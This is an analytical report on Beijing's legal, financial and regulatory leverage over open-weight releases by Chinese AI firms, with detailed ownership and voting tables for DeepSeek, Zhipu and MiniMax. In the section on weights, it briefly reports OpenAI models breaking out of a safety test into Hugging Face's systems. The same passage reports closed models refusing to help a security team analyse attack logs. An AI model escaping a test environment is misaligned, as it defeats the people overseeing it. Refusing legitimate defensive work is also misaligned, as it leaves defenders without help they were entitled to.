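# Beijing's leverage over DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Chinese AI start-ups

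## The companies, the agencies and what a halt would mean

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. The best-known companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and people outside China run their models on their own machines, often without paying. The Chinese government has so far let the releases continue. Whether it could stop them depends on several kinds of power that work differently but are often confused: shares in the companies, state money, access to national leaders, control over staff, and law.

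### Weights and open releases

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) describes as "the values that help AI systems make decisions". Anyone who has the file can run the model. Companies state a model's size in parameters, which is roughly the number of weights, and the largest Chinese models now have between two and three trillion.

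A company can keep a model closed by holding the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model. It can also release the model openly by posting the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which is American, or ModelScope, which is Alibaba's. Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks, though the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Many companies sell access to a model while also giving away its weights.

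In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for all users worldwide, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times. It could do this because the models' weights were on servers it controlled.

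News emerged the following month that OpenAI models had broken out of a safety test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to help go through more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial closed models would not process logs containing real attack code. So the team ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用，并真正掌握在使用者手中* (2026). Zhipu had published the model in June and did not need to do anything more. Neither Zhipu nor any ministry in Beijing could have switched that copy off. A company can take down its download page and write a stricter licence for the next version, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working. An order from Beijing can therefore restrict only models that nobody has published yet.

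### The five companies

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model whose weights it gave away. Its newest open model in an October survey by Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), is V4.1 Flash 1017. According to foreign press reports cited in 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, the company has so far raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A central state fund also holds shares.

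Qwen is a team inside Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, so leverage over Qwen means leverage over Alibaba. The state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Qwen's latest open model, the small Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December 2026 under a licence that lets anyone in the world download it, deploy it and sell services with it, as 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports. The flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba has kept it closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

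The other three are among the start-ups that the press calls the "AI tigers". Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company's share price jumped when it made GLM-5.2 open source in June. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3, its latest open flagship, for two extra weeks of safety tests because of the model's hacking ability, and published them on 28 August, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026).

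Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Among the five companies' best models, Moonshot's is the most clearly open.

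MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its latest model with published weights is the 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash, from 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). On 3 December it launched a much bigger flagship, M4, and said it would publish the weights some weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

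At the start of December, three of the five had a flagship that customers could use but not download: Qwen4-Max, M4 and Zhipu's newest, GLM-5.4. Zhipu's announcement, covered by 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), promised to open GLM-5.4 "responsibly" but gave no date. Companies have commercial and safety reasons to wait or to keep a model closed, so a closed flagship is not in itself evidence that an official asked for it. But the habit of selling a model first and publishing its weights later gives officials a few weeks in which they can see what the model does and still order the company not to release it.

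### The agencies

China has no ministry of AI. Power over the industry lies with several bodies, and they control different things.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs controls on technology exports. It is the obvious candidate to issue an order about open releases, since posting a file where foreigners can download it looks a lot like exporting it. Over about a month before 8 July 2026, the ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people who were not authorised to speak. Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open models. The ministry and the companies did not answer Reuters' questions.

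Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, attended those meetings too. The NDRC steers investment, and in April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, including public AI services, and a company needs its clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Webster describes the rules for AI services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship. The CAC's control over open releases is mostly indirect, because publishing a model file is different from running a service. But if a company annoyed the CAC, the agency could make it very hard for the company to operate its app.

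Two more ministries play smaller roles. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and helps MOFCOM draw up the export catalogue, the list of technologies whose export Beijing bans or allows only under licence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, technical standards and telecoms licences.

Provincial and city governments also have some influence. Their commerce departments process applications for technology export licences, and their guidance funds (government-financed funds meant to steer capital into chosen industries) invest in local start-ups. They also like to take credit for local companies' work. In August the capital's official newspaper, 北京日报, presented Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from Xiaomi and ByteDance as successes for the city in *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026). A nationwide order would be unlikely to come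 from a city government, but cities would help carry it out, and some would be hurting companies they had promoted and funded.

### Four different orders

"Halt" here means a government order that stops some or all future open releases. The order need not be a published rule. A call from an official counts, if the company treats it as an instruction. A company's own decision to stay closed does not count, and neither does an order that only cuts off foreign customers of a closed model. That leaves four forms:

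1. Approval before each release. The company must ask, and officials can agree, refuse or sit on the request.
2. A ban above a threshold of capability or size. Smaller or weaker models stay open.
3. Release inside China only. Chinese users can download the weights and foreigners can't.
4. A ban on all open releases, down to models that run on a laptop.

The effect of an approval rule depends on how officials use it. They could let models flow freely for years and then, with no new law, stop the flow within a week. MOFCOM's export proposal of October 2026 comes closest to this kind of rule, though Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about it overblown, since it would set open-source technology up for automatic approval. DeepSeek has voluntarily adopted something similar. Under a policy it published in December 2026, a model cleared for online use needs a separate internal approval before its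 weights can be released, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. A government approval step would fit easily into this process.

Parameter count would be an easy threshold for a ban because officials can check it without running any tests, but it is a poor guide to ability. In August, GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Beijing newspaper had just called Kimi K3 the largest open model yet. A limit of one trillion parameters would have allowed GLM-5.3 but blocked Kimi K3.

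Test scores pose a different problem, because a score written into a regulation would be out of date within months. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60 on that index in August. In December Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade, scored 47, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), presumably because the index had become harder.

DeepSeek's policy compares each new model with other models that exist at the time, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest open one, but a model that equals or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below its red lines, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its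 most capable model weights* (2026). A ministry could copy this scheme almost word for word, and its threshold would then move each time anyone, in any country, published a stronger model.

An order allowing release only inside China would spare Chinese developers, which makes it attractive in theory. Alibaba put Qwen4-35B-A3B on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. Such an order would bar release on Hugging Face, require checks on who downloads the model, and rule out licences that grant worldwide rights. The model would also leak more easily than under other forms of halt, because thousands of people would hold the file lawfully and any one of them could send it abroad.

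A ban on all open releases would be the easiest kind to write and enforce, because nobody would have to measure anything or check anyone's nationality. It would also do the most damage to the Chinese firms and universities that build on small open models.

At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed three levels of control over AI releases, according to Reuters. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, more advanced technology would require a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would either be kept from public release or be restricted to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised the discussion. The proposal came from scholars, and Reuters presented it only as a hint of what officials might do.

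### Four premises

The claim that Beijing could stop China's open models rests on four premises:

1. Beijing has a channel through which to give the order.
2. The company would obey.
3. Obedience would stop the models spreading.
4. Beijing would want this.

Legal authority, company compliance and the effect of a halt on which models are available can each fail while the others hold. A ministry might have wide powers over exports but no settled rule on whether posting a model file online is an export. A company might get a clear order and try to avoid it, for instance by leaving the country. Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities had opened investigations in 2026 into Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. Or every company might obey fully while older copies kept circulating overseas and someone outside China published an equally good model.

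The premises also depend on each other. Webster writes that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". From this he concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable, but it needs the first two premises. If Beijing had no workable channel, or expected companies to evade its orders, the steady releases would be much weaker evidence of what it wants. Webster assumes the ability and argues mainly about willingness. Beijing very likely has some ability, but how much it has, and whether it would work for all four orders or only one or two, has to be judged from the evidence on each kind of leverage.

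Three of those kinds are confused most often. Ownership means holding shares, along with any votes and board seats they carry. Officials have influence when a company has reasons to do what they would like even where no rule requires it, such as wanting state contracts, scarce chips or a minister's goodwill. Legal authority is the power to give an order and punish those who ignore it.

Most states have legal authority over companies in which they own no shares. Washington did not need shares in Anthropic to get Fable and Mythos switched off, nor did the NDRC need shares in Manus to make Meta give it up. The power that comes with a shareholding also varies. A state fund with a few per cent of a start-up may have no vote that matters, while a "golden share", a state holding of often just 1% with special rights attached, can carry a veto. A state fund's investment in DeepSeek is therefore not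 enough to establish how much more Beijing can make the company do than it could before.

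## Who owns and controls DeepSeek

Until June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors, state or private. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it with profits from a hedge fund. DeepSeek has since raised more than 150 billion yuan, partly from a central government fund and state-backed companies, but Liang still controls nearly all the votes.

### The hedge fund years

Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, in the mid-2010s. Computer models choose the fund's trades, and training those models takes a lot of chips. By the time Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 chips to China in 2022, High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 of them, which very few Chinese AI start-ups could match.

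DeepSeek's operating company was founded in July 2023 with registered capital of 1 million yuan, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). Its funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Hedge funds earn fees on their clients' money and usually take a share of the gains. High-Flyer's owners could spend those earnings as they liked, and the fund paid all of DeepSeek's costs from its own balance sheet until 2026, as Dina reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). DeepSeek had no outside investors to object to lost sales when it released R1 for free in January 2025.

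DeepSeek also had no investor through whom officials could pressure it. But High-Flyer makes its money on Chinese stock markets, where the securities regulator sets the rules for computerised trading, so officials could always have reduced DeepSeek's income without owning shares in it.

### The June 2026 round

DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 51 billion yuan, or a little over $7 billion. Liang supplied around 20 billion yuan of that himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), a South China Morning Post report that relies partly on unnamed sources. There had been speculation that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip investment fund known as the "Big Fund", would lead the round.

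In the end, Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and CATL and an affiliated fund about 5 billion, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms invested around 3 billion each. The China National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about 980 million, less than 2% of the total.

In an unusual arrangement, every outside investor except the national AI fund bought into a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, which owns shares in DeepSeek. Investors in a limited partnership supply money and share the gains, while a managing partner runs the partnership and decides how to vote its shares. Liang owns 99% of the managing partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. Tencent supplied a third of the partnership's money but has no vote at DeepSeek's shareholder meetings. These investors must also wait five years before selling,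 according to 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026).

The national AI fund holds its shares in DeepSeek directly, so it can vote them.

The company registry confirms the partnership, its managing partner and the fund's direct holding. The five-year rule comes only from press reports, because DeepSeek has not published the contracts. The investors' lack of votes also comes from press reports, but is expected given the structure. Reuters' account, which Dina summarises, gives the same figures for the size of the round and Liang's 20 billion.

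Reports of the valuation vary more. Reuters put it between $52 billion and $59 billion, and one of Jiang's sources put it at about 400 billion yuan, the top of that range. The registered stakes allow a check. The national AI fund came out of the round with about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the investors' partnership with about 8.52%, according to 科创板日报's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). If 980 million yuan bought 0.28%, then the whole company was worth

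0.98 billion ÷ 0.0028 = 350 billion yuan.

The partnership's 30 billion yuan for 8.52% implies almost the same valuation, about 352 billion yuan. That is about $52 billion, the bottom of Reuters' range. Subtracting the 50 billion yuan of new money from 400 billion also gives 350 billion, so the reports may differ only in whether they count that money.

The valuation used makes little difference to the state's share. One billion yuan would buy 0.30% at a valuation of 330 billion, and 980 million would buy a little under 0.25% at 400 billion.

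### What 0.28% can do

The fund's stake is too small to change the result of any shareholder vote in which it opposes Liang. Shareholders in a Chinese limited liability company normally vote in proportion to their capital, and the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need a two-thirds majority.

It does get information. China's Company Law lets any direct shareholder in this type of company, however small its stake, read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the financial reports and ask to see the accounting books. Fund managers also have an ordinary business reason to call DeepSeek and ask how things are going. This probably helps Beijing only a little, since a ministry that wants to know about DeepSeek's next model can ask the company directly.

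Public information does not show whether the national AI fund can veto any of DeepSeek's decisions. Investors in start-ups often negotiate a right to block particular decisions, and a stake as small as a golden share can carry one, but the registry records only stakes, not private contracts. Any veto over open releases would have to be quite specific, because publishing weights is a management decision that would not normally come before the shareholders.

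The national AI fund may have received special treatment because it demanded a say in DeepSeek, or because its own rules bar it from investing through the partnership. One state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because of such a restriction, according to a person who spoke to 科创板日报. If the national fund has a similar rule, DeepSeek may have made an exception because it wanted a national fund among its shareholders. The small size of the investment fits the rule-based explanation better but doesn't prove it, since the golden shares show that even a small stake can carry influence.

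### The October 2026 round

DeepSeek was looking for more money by mid-July. It sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times reported in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) that the money was meant for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring.

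Far more state money came in this time. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, and the registry named them in November. They bought into a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. 科创板日报 lists each partner's share:

- China Mobile's investment arm and a unit of the broker CITIC Securities have 7.65% each.
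- An entity linked to the investment arm of China Life, the state insurer, has 4.78%.
- China Telecom has 2.87%.
- Two entities linked to the investment bank CICC have 1.91% between them.

Together they hold just under 25% of the partnership. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.57%, so at the same price this group would have paid about 26 billion. The partnership owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, which gives the group an indirect interest of about 4.3%. This is a rough count, since some of these entities may also manage private money and other partners may also hold state money. In September 腾讯科技 relayed a report that an investment platform owned by the city of Hefei would join. No partner on the November list is openly owned by Hefei, though the platform could have invested through one of the funds.

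Even so, the 4.3% stake is about eleven times the national AI fund's, and it carries no vote. The second round separated investment from voting rights in the same way as the first, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) points out that Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce manages both partnerships. The company contributed only 0.0001% of the second partnership's capital.

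The national AI fund invested again, directly as before, and its stake rose to 0.39%. Without the new investment, its stake would have shrunk to 0.23%. At the price Tencent paid, the new shares cost the fund about 980 million yuan, the same amount as in June.

The registry change of 17 November left DeepSeek with five shareholders, whose stakes appear in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026):

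| Shareholder | Stake | Who decides its votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Its managing partner; Liang appears to own most of the partnership |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for second-round investors | 17.27% | Hangzhou Chengce, which Liang controls |
| Hangzhou Chengli, for first-round investors | 7.04% | Hangzhou Chengce, which Liang controls |
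| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67.42% of the company, according to IT之家, which describes his control as unchanged. He has almost no money in the two investor partnerships, so about 42 percentage points of his stake must come through Ningbo Cheng'en. He would then own roughly 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en.

If Liang also directs Ningbo Cheng'en's votes, he controls 99.6% of the votes in DeepSeek, and the national AI fund has the other 0.4%. Without the partnership's votes, he would have 49.9%, just short of a majority. But he owns five-sixths of the partnership, so it is hard to see who could make it vote against him.

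Liang's bargaining position was as strong as his voting position. A person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报 that investors who asked for better terms through their fund managers almost always heard that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind the funds and turned away one investor whom several fund managers had been competing to sign up.

### The Shanghai listing

DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In July, the foreign press reported that it would apply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and list during 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. It plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. 金融界 reported that by September CITIC Securities had started examining DeepSeek's books, but that the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that begins the listing process. In October,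 The Wall Street Journal's sources said DeepSeek could list early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

A listing would not give Beijing voting control of DeepSeek. 腾讯科技 reported that the waiting period for second-round investors may be three years instead of five, to suit the listing rules. Once the waiting periods end, the two investor partnerships can sell their DeepSeek shares, along with the votes attached to them. But even if state funds bought the partnerships' entire combined stake of 24.3%, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en would still have about 75%, before dilution from any new shares DeepSeek issues in the listing.

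A stock market listing would weaken the national AI fund's ordinary rights. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, where a shareholder needs 3% to demand access to the accounting books and 1% to put a proposal on the agenda, and the fund has only 0.39%. But the prospectus would have to describe DeepSeek's shareholders and how they control it, so it might show whether the fund has any special rights.

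Beijing's main leverage over DeepSeek is its power to approve a stock market listing. The Shanghai exchange has to approve the application and the China Securities Regulatory Commission has to register it, and either can delay. While the application is pending, DeepSeek has a strong reason not to annoy anyone in government. So do its investors, who paid a very high price and will want to sell on a public market. They can't outvote Liang, but they can urge him not to risk a year's delay by fighting a ministry over one model's weights.

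Beijing would have the same leverage over the listing even if the national AI fund had never bought a stake.

### Ownership as a guide to control

Beijing's small shareholding in DeepSeek is probably a poor measure of its control over the company. The state owned none of DeepSeek when R1 came out, and acquired about a quarter of one per cent in the summer of 2026. But DeepSeek was a Chinese company with Chinese staff throughout, subject to the same export rules and the same internet regulator, so Beijing had power over it even before the state owned any shares.

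Because the stake is small, officials can't use a shareholder meeting to replace Liang or change the company's policy on open releases. They would have to approach him from outside the company, with a legal order or a private request.

The state's shareholding does not give it enough votes to control DeepSeek, unless it also has a hidden veto. DeepSeek's behaviour offers little evidence of state control either. In October, three months after the national AI fund appeared on the shareholder register, the company released V4.1 Flash 1017 with open weights. The fund may have had no say over releases, or it may have had a say and not objected.

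The state-backed investors' acceptance of Liang's terms is also weaker evidence of his independence than it looks. China Mobile's investment arm wanted a stake in the most sought-after start-up in China and accepted the going terms. Its willingness to invest without a vote is very little evidence of what Liang would do if a minister called with a request.

Beijing probably can't use its investment as leverage over DeepSeek for now, because the state-backed investors have already paid and the waiting period ties them to the company for years. 腾讯科技 reports that DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, on revenue of 475 million, a tiny loss compared with the sums it has raised. Global Times expects spending on computing power to rise sharply, perhaps several times over. If DeepSeek needed another 100 billion yuan in 2028, it would have to care more about what state investors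 thought. Until then, some of them matter more as business partners than as shareholders. China Mobile and China Telecom run networks and data centres, and CITIC Securities is preparing the listing.

Liang's voting control protects DeepSeek from a takeover but not from official pressure on Liang himself, and it may even make an order easier to carry out. At a company with several strong shareholders, officials might have to win over a divided board, and an investor who stood to lose money could resist. At DeepSeek they need to persuade only Liang, and if he agreed to stop publishing weights, no other shareholder could overrule him.

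## State money in Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu took state money much earlier than DeepSeek, when Zhipu was losing a lot of money and could not dictate terms. City and district governments provided most of the money in its last private funding round. They ended up with only about 11% of the company, split among seven funds, while the founders have almost three times as many votes. MiniMax seems to have needed little or no Chinese state money. The information about Moonshot is incomplete.

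### How a guidance fund works

A Chinese city that wants a stake in a start-up usually buys it through a guidance fund. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, trace these funds to 2005 and describe them as partnerships between governments and private venture capital. Most have the same legal form as Liang's investor partnerships at DeepSeek. The government's holding company supplies money, and a manager picks the investments and votes the shares. According to Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025*, guidance funds are typically funds of funds, meaning they invest in other funds, which then buy the start-up's shares.

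On paper, the managers have a lot of freedom. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020) reports that private money was normally supposed to make up the majority, that local rules generally capped the government's share at 20% to 30%, and that the finance ministry urged officials to let private managers do their jobs. But many managers complained that governments overrode their investment decisions, according to Han's *Four Things to Know About the State's Role in China's Private Investment* (2020).

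Cities want local investment as well as a financial return. Han describes local governments that refused to give a fund money until it promised to invest a certain amount locally. A start-up can help the fund keep that promise by opening a subsidiary in the city and hiring there. Since 2025, national policy has allowed governments to relax or drop these conditions, according to Chambers.

Many investors in Chinese start-ups, state and private, also ask for a buy-back clause, which lets them demand their money back, usually with interest, if the company fails to list on a stock exchange by an agreed date. State investors have a particular reason to enforce these clauses. Under rules such as "no loss of state assets" and "lifetime accountability", an official who writes off a bad investment may have to answer for it years later, so suing the founder is safer. KrASIA's *How will China's government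 investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* links this caution to a wave of buy-back lawsuits.

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 guidance funds by early 2020. By July 2025, government-sponsored investment funds were worth nearly 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion), according to Yicai's *China Proposes Negative List for Gov't-Backed Funds to Prevent Misguided Investments*. The NDRC had just drafted rules to curb local governments' bad investments through them.

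The funds belong to governments that compete with each other. In The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, the Chinese economist Lan Xiaohuan describes them as a tool for attracting investment. Hangzhou and Chengdu may both want a start-up's new research office, but only one can get it. A start-up with five cities among its shareholders therefore has five investors who each want something different from it, and none has much reason to care whether foreigners can download its models.

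### Zhipu's city investors

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, and the university incubated it. Venture capital firms and technology companies, including Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent, supplied most of its early money. City money arrived in bulk from late 2024. Zhipu set out the amounts in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing:

| Government behind the fund | Paid (million yuan) | Round completed | Stake after listing |
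|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing city | 400 | November 2024 and May 2025 | 1.81% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | December 2024 | 1.88% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | December 2024 | 1.13% |
| Hangzhou | 350 | May 2025 | 1.31% |
| Zhuhai | 500 | May 2025 | 1.88% |
| Chengdu's high-tech zone | 300 | May 2025 | 1.13% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | May 2025 | 1.88% |

Governments supplied nearly all the money in these seven funds, far above the old caps of 20% to 30%. The funds invested 2.85 billion yuan in total, of which 2.65 billion went into Zhipu's last private round. That was about 60% of the 4.38 billion the round raised. A Tianjin fund put in another 950 million. It has a private manager, but a district government supplied two-thirds of its capital.

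Zhipu badly needed the money. Its revenue for all of 2024 was 312 million yuan, and it lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, mainly because of development costs such as computing power, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

The cities' announcements are not a reliable guide to what they paid. In July 2025 two Shanghai state investors held a signing ceremony for a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). Zhipu's prospectus shows that a fund backed by the same two investors bought 500 million yuan of shares.

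The cities probably got local subsidiaries in return for their investment. Zhipu has subsidiaries named after Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai, Shanghai and Tianjin. It set up the Tianjin one in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount the Tianjin fund invested two months later. A Beijing subsidiary from September 2024 has registered capital of 300 million yuan, the same amount Daxing district's fund invested. The matching sums suggest that the governments wanted their money spent locally.

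After the listing in January 2026, the seven funds held 11.0% of Zhipu. Adding three mixed funds brings the total to about 18%: the Tianjin fund, one that manages money for the national social security fund, and one whose manager belongs to Hunan province. The 18% still excludes some state money. For instance, Kunshan's city government supplied 30% of another Zhipu shareholder, a fund run by the private venture firm Qiming. This gives Kunshan a financial interest in Zhipu, but Qiming's partners manage the fund, so the city probably has no say over how it votes.

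Zhipu's founders, their holding company and two staff shareholding partnerships have agreed to vote together. Chang and Li (2025), in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, put this group at 36.96% of the votes in April 2025. New share sales had cut that to about 30.2% by the listing, but the group is still by far the largest bloc. The biggest decisions at a Chinese joint-stock company need two-thirds of the votes cast, so the group can block them on its own unless shareholders vote more than about 90% of all shares.

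### MiniMax and Moonshot

MiniMax's controlling shareholders are companies tied to its founder, Yan Junjie, according to its prospectus. Yicai's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* wrongly described Alibaba, the game developer miHoYo, the investment firm IDG and Tencent as the controlling shareholders. Before the listing, Alibaba held 13.7% of MiniMax, miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%.

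Yan's control comes from shares that carry extra votes. After the listing, his direct stake of 3.77% carried 11.12% of the votes, while another shareholder's 1.64% carried only 0.48%, according to Taibo. Each of Yan's shares therefore has about ten votes. If his companies hold all the ten-vote shares, they have a little over three-quarters of the votes on ordinary business. A few reserved matters follow different voting rules.

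The most prominent government investor in MiniMax's listing was Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, ADIA, which bought $65 million of shares, more than twice what Alibaba bought. MiniMax earns money from app subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising and API fees. It also had almost $1.1 billion in cash before it listed, so it had less need than Zhipu to ask a city government for help.

Moonshot's ownership is harder to establish. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company, though later funding rounds will have changed that share. Tencent and the venture firm HongShan are also reported investors. These reports don't rule out a state fund among the shareholders, or special voting rights for the founder, Yang Zhilin.

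| Company | Known Chinese state share | Largest holder | Who controls the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 11% through seven city and district funds; about 18% with mixed funds | Founders' group, 30.2% | The founders' group leads, without a majority |
| MiniMax | None among the large holders named at listing | Yan Junjie's companies, about a quarter | Yan, through ten-vote shares |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Alibaba had about 36% in early 2024 | Unknown |

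The Zhipu and MiniMax figures date from around their listings in January 2026, and both companies' shares have changed hands since.

### Votes

The city funds can't use their votes to stop Zhipu from publishing a model. Management makes that decision, as at DeepSeek, and the funds couldn't replace management with 11% of the shares, or even 18%, while the founders hold 30%. The funds would also have to agree with each other, and they answer to governments in five cities. The central government could in theory order them all to vote the same way, but it would be easier for a ministry to call Zhipu directly.

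The investors had more formal power before the listing. They approved Zhipu's annual budget and had special rights, including access to information, nominating directors and buy-backs. Those rights had ended by the time the shares began trading. Zhuhai and Chengdu are now ordinary shareholders with less than 2% each. A fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco has 1.13%, the same as Chengdu.

### Access

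A state investor has good reasons to visit a company, ask about its plans and introduce its managers to other officials. Shanghai's Zhangjiang Group, one of the two investors at the signing ceremony, also leads a "Model Power Community" that connects AI firms with suppliers and customers. TMTPost reports that Zhipu joined in March 2025, several months before the ceremony. Local officials with such ties to a company would probably hear about a big model before its release, and could pass on a ministry's request.

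That would help officials carry out an order requiring approval before each release, since they need to know what is coming. But it would not make Zhipu comply if they refused approval, because access only puts pressure on a company that fears what officials might do next.

The officials with the best access may also be the least keen on a halt to the releases. In late June 2026 the stock market valued Zhipu at $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Its share price had jumped that month when it made GLM-5.2 open source. At the late June valuation, the seven funds' shares were worth around $13 billion, about thirty times what they had paid. Chinese law bars the funds from selling until January 2027, a year after the listing. A district official who expects to report a gain that large would not want a ministry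 to stop the releases just before the fund can sell.

### Dependence

Dependence on the next funding round or contract is the strongest of the three effects, and for Zhipu it peaked in the second half of 2025. To apply for a listing, the company had suspended its investors' right to make it buy back their shares. That right would have returned if the exchange or a regulator had rejected the application, or if Zhipu had failed to list within a year. Earlier investors could then have asked for their money back when Zhipu had raised nothing from the listing. It had raised 8.36 billion yuan from them and spent more than half, so an official who could hold up the listing could have threatened the company's survival.

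Zhipu released its flagship GLM-4.5 with open weights in July 2025, weeks after it first applied, so it either expected no objection or had already checked. This is decent evidence that officials were content with open releases at the time. It is much weaker evidence about whether Zhipu would have defied them, though in that position it almost certainly would not have.

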